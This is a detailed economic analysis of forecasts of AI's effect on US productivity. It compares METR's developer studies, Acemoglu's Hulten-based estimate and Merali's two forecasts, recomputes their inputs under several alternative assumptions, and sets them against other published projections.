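METR's researchers don't trust the new figures. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed also held back some tasks they were unwilling to do without it. Both problems probably led the study to underestimate AI's benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

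Self-reports suggest faster progress but are less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Merali's design avoids some of these problems, because participants can't choose their tasks and the comparison between models doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR has since tried a similar approach in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, or 45% less time.

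That is far more than Merali's 8% a year, but the work was very different. METR's participants had a full working day and could measure their progress by timing the program, while Merali's consultants had to judge for themselves whether a memo was good.

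## From the experiments to forecasts of US productivity

Merali converts speedups on particular tasks into gains in national productivity using a formula that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu based on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a small efficiency gain in one activity raises total factor productivity (TFP, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital) by that gain times the activity's share of the economy. For example, if accounting made up 2% of the economy and became 5% more efficient, TFP would rise by 0.1%.

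### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies four numbers to estimate how much AI will raise US productivity over ten years:

1. About 20% of labor tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to AI, meaning that it could affect more than half of the activities involved. This comes from ratings of over 19,000 tasks by Eloundou and colleagues.
2. Firms can profitably use AI on 23% of the exposed tasks within ten years. This comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues.
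3. AI cuts labor costs on those tasks by 27%.
4. Labor accounts for 0.535 of the cost of exposed tasks, and capital for the rest.

The product, 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, is about 0.0066, or 0.66% over the whole decade.

The 27% is the average of two early studies. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer service workers resolved problems about 14% faster with an AI assistant, although the best fifth of workers did not improve. Noy and Zhang found that professionals finished short writing tasks 40% faster with ChatGPT. Acemoglu left out a third study, in which programmers worked 56% faster, because its task was unusually well defined. Including it would raise the estimate to 0.89%.

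Acemoglu considers even 0.66% an upper bound, because the studies used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Assuming that AI saves only a quarter as much on these harder tasks, he lowers the estimate to 0.53%. His view had hardly changed by June 2026, when *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave the figure as roughly 0.55%.

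Merali uses a labor share of 0.57 instead of 0.535. The higher figure comes from an April 2024 draft of Acemoglu's paper, which put the TFP gain at 0.71%. Acemoglu later revised the share, and the working paper that Merali cites already gives a gain of 0.66%. Using 0.535 would lower Merali's two forecasts only slightly, from 6.9% to 6.5% and from 19.9% to 18.6% (this reference's own calculation).

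### Merali's two forecasts

Merali's main objection is that Acemoglu holds AI's capabilities fixed. The call center's assistant used a model from 2020 or 2021, and by 2024 much larger models had surpassed both it and the version of ChatGPT in the writing study. A ten-year forecast based on those two models leaves out the progress made by 2024 and any made later.

In the 2024 paper, Merali therefore uses the translation results to scale up the savings found in the two studies. Merali estimates that a model the size of the call center's gives translators 54.9% of the benefit of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model in the experiment, and that a model the size of ChatGPT gives 72.8%. If the same ratios hold for other work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise the savings from 14% to 25.5% in the call center (14 / 0.549) and from 40% to 54.9% in the writing tasks (40 / 0.728). Merali thinks these estimates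 are cautious, because translation is one of the occupations most exposed to AI and small models probably capture more of the possible gain there than elsewhere.

Extending the trend to the models of 2030 gives savings of 39.1% and 84.4%. Merali reports their average as 61.2%, although it is actually 61.75%. The forecast is then

0.199 × 0.612 × 0.57 ≈ 6.9%.

The paper is inconsistent about how much training compute the models of 2030 will use. Merali attributes to Epoch AI both an estimate on the order of 10³⁰ FLOP and a forecast of 10,000-fold growth in six years, which would take models from 10²⁵ to only 10²⁹. The projected 2030 savings imply a third figure, about 10^28.5 FLOP. In Merali's ratios, each tenfold increase in compute adds 17.9 points (72.8 − 54.9), and the 2030 savings are about 153% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which corresponds to three tenfold increases over Claude's compute.

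By this reference's own calculations, the same line would give a forecast of 7.4% at 10²⁹ FLOP and 8.2% at 10³⁰. The error therefore makes the forecast too low. But correcting it raises another problem, because at 10³⁰ FLOP the writing tasks would already take 99% less time, and the straight line can't continue past 100%.

For the second forecast, Merali drops the two older studies and starts from the 2025 experiment's 81% gain in base earnings per minute. Merali then assumes that task time falls by 8% a year and takes the fifth year as representative of the decade:

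1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 ≈ 1.751, or a 175.1% productivity gain,

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9%.

The 2025 paper labels this a gain in GDP, but the formula gives the gain in TFP. GDP usually rises by more, because higher productivity encourages investment. Acemoglu, for instance, estimates that a 0.66% gain in TFP would raise GDP by 0.93% to 1.16%.

Merali suggests that both forecasts may be lower bounds, since they leave out new kinds of work and the possibility that AI speeds up research itself. The gain from faster research may be small at first. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic's research institute, estimates that faster discovery adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030, even in its most extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take years to accumulate.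 The paper describes this estimate as probably a lower bound too, because its model omits some of the ways AI could speed up its own development.

### How much comes from better models?

Merali makes large changes to two of Acemoglu's inputs, only one of which is related to the experiments. The table shows the results of changing them one at a time. These are this reference's own calculations, with a labor share of 0.57 throughout.

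| | 2024 forecast | 2025 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's other inputs | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Profitable share raised from 23% to 100% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Task gain also raised from 27% | 6.9% | 19.9% |

Raising the profitable share multiplies the result by 4.3 in both papers. The larger task gain multiplies it by 2.3 in the 2024 paper and by 6.5 in the 2025 paper. Most of the difference between the 2024 forecast and Acemoglu's therefore comes from an assumption about costs, not from the scaling results. The factor of 6.5 combines a factor of 3.0 for the higher starting point (81% against 27%) and one of 2.2 for future progress.

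Merali argues for 100% because running a language model costs very little. Computer vision can require cameras and other equipment, but all the AI help in the translation experiment cost less than a dollar. The price of a given level of performance was also falling about tenfold a year. Acemoglu admits that applying the computer vision figure to all of AI is "not an innocuous step".

However, the 23% is also the only input in Acemoglu's formula that allows for slow adoption. Setting it to 100% implies that workers will use AI on every exposed task in the economy within the decade. A firm may be slow to do this even if the model is free, because it has to train staff, check the output and reorganize work around the new tool. Acemoglu cites research on earlier digital technologies that predicts productivity can stay flat for at least 20 years while firms make such changes.

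Other forecasters treat adoption as a separate step. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with a timeline based on how the commercial web and cloud computing spread. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 workers and firms used AI about 10% of the time on tasks it could affect. In their scenarios, that share rises to 20%, 40% or 60% by 2030. If adoption were 60% instead of 100%, Merali's 19.9% would be 11.9% (this reference's own calculation).

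### Testing the 20%

The 2025 forecast is also sensitive to how Merali measures the gain on each task. Each row below changes one part of the calculation and keeps the rest the same. These calculations are this reference's own.

| Change | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 19.9% |
| Start from the unadjusted 50% gain in earnings per minute | 14.5% |
| Start from the 7% to 10% gain implied by average task time | 7.0% to 7.6% |
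| Use year ten instead of year five | 36.0% |
| Measure the task gain as a log cost decline (1.01) | 11.5% |
| Measure the task gain as a cost saving (64%) | 7.2% |

The first two changes replace the 81%, which overstates the gain, with figures based on the control group's actual averages.

The 8% annual improvement is an even weaker input, because it partly reflects the benefit of having any model at all. The forecast already includes that benefit in the 81%, so it counts some of it twice. If models stopped improving, the formula would give 9.2% from the 81% starting point and 5.7% from the 50% one.

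Merali's choice of year five, by contrast, lowers the forecast. Acemoglu's formula compares the economy at the end of ten years with the same economy without AI, so the input should be the gain in year ten. By then, gains of 8% a year would have made workers with AI more than four times as productive as workers without it, and the forecast would be 36%. The year-five gain is closer to the average over the decade.

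### Why large gains strain the theorem

The last two rows of the table matter most because they concern the formula. Acemoglu's 27% is a cost saving, while Merali's 175% is a gain in output per hour. For small changes the two measures are nearly equal. A worker who becomes 5% more productive needs 4.8% less time for the same work, but one who becomes 175% more productive needs 64% less. Multiplying by 1.75 instead of 0.64 therefore almost triples the forecast.

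Labor on exposed tasks makes up 11.3% of the economy in Merali's inputs (0.199 × 0.57). A cost saving can't exceed 100%, so the forecast from Acemoglu's version of the formula could not exceed 11.3%, even if AI did all of that work for free. Merali's forecast of 19.9% is well above that.

The cost-saving version has its own bias, since it ignores the extra work people would buy at the lower price. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily an economy shifts toward tasks that become cheaper. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.5. If one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, people use only about 5% more of it, so total spending on that task falls. For an elasticity σ other than 1, the exact gain with Merali's inputs is

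[0.887 + 0.113 × 0.364^(1−σ)]^(1/(σ−1)) − 1,

where 0.113 is the share of exposed labor and 0.364 is its cost after the improvement, as a fraction of the original cost. An elasticity of 0.5 gives 9.6%. Merali's 19.9% is exactly right for an elasticity of 2, at which spending would move strongly toward the tasks AI has made cheaper. (These are this reference's own calculations.) Published estimates range from below one to above one, so 9.6% isn't certain either, but an elasticity of 2 is a strong assumption to leave unstated.

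When the elasticity is low, the tasks that improve slowly limit the total gain. Suppose a consulting project takes ten hours of analysis and ten hours of client meetings. If AI cuts the analysis to one hour, the project takes eleven hours instead of twenty. Making the analysis another ten times faster saves only 54 more minutes, and the meetings still take ten hours. Korinek and colleagues call the remaining human tasks "the weak link". Hulten's theorem uses each task's share of spending before the change, so it doesn't capture this effect when the change is large.

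Firms can reduce the problem by giving AI more of the slow tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that capital's productivity on individual tasks has historically grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labor's. In their account, the main benefit of automation comes from replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines. Merali's forecasts include only the gains of people working with AI, so they could be too low if firms automate many tasks completely.

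### Comparison with other forecasts

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs of several forecasts side by side. The table below adds Merali's. The annual rates for Merali were calculated for this report.

| | Exposed tasks | Share of those done with AI | Gain per task | Labor share | TFP gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.535 | 0.66% in 10 years | 0.07 |
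| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.68 |
| Merali (2024) | 19.9% | 100% | 61.2% | 0.57 | 6.9% in 10 years | 0.7 |
| Merali (2025) | 19.9% | 100% | 175.1% | 0.57 | 19.9% in 10 years | 1.8 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 56.8% | 0.60 | 3.1% in 6 years | 0.51 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 122.6% | 0.60 | 13.4% in 6 years | 2.10 |

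Aghion and Bunel's 2024 forecast is almost the same as Merali's first one, but they assume that AI affects three times as many tasks, that firms use it on half of them, and that it saves less on each. Their agreement is therefore weak support for either forecast.

The best reason to think Merali's forecasts could be too low, also shown in the table, is that Merali assumes models will improve greatly over a decade but the share of tasks they can help with will stay at 19.9%. Korinek and colleagues let that share reach 30% or 50% in the two scenarios shown. With 30% instead of 19.9%, the log version of Merali's 2025 forecast rises from 11.5% to 17.3% (this reference's calculation).

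Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They enter task gains as logarithms, which avoids the overstatement that comes from using a large percentage. In these units, Merali's task gain is 1.01, compared with 0.80 in the extreme scenario, although Merali's forecast covers a longer period. In the substantial scenario, GDP in 2030 is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI, and in the extreme scenario it is 32% higher. The median answers in Korinek and colleagues' survey of 10,980 US adults implied an outcome close to the substantial scenario.

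A 20% gain over a decade is far less than the explosive growth that some people in the AI industry predict. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. If the US economy grew by 2% a year without AI, as Korinek and colleagues assume, the gain Merali forecasts would raise growth to about 3.8% a year, not counting any extra investment (this reference's own calculation).

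Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep growing rapidly, but doubt that the rest of the economy will keep up. Explosive economic growth would require fast automation across the whole economy and continued high spending on whatever AI automates. Firms would also have to invest enough to produce the extra output, and find buyers for it.

### Evidence from the economy so far

Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the US labor market so far as relatively muted, even though AI use has grown rapidly. In their view, either the effects will remain modest or the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change. The data so far would look much the same in either case.

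Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau surveys in which 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, and note that these firms used it on few of their tasks. They assume a productivity gain of 35% to 57% in mid-2026 for tasks that people do with AI, based on field trials and results at leading firms. Merali's 81% starting point is well above that range, while the unadjusted 50% falls inside it. Both of Merali's forecasts assume that the whole gain on a task reaches the final product. Experiments that time single tasks can't test this assumption.
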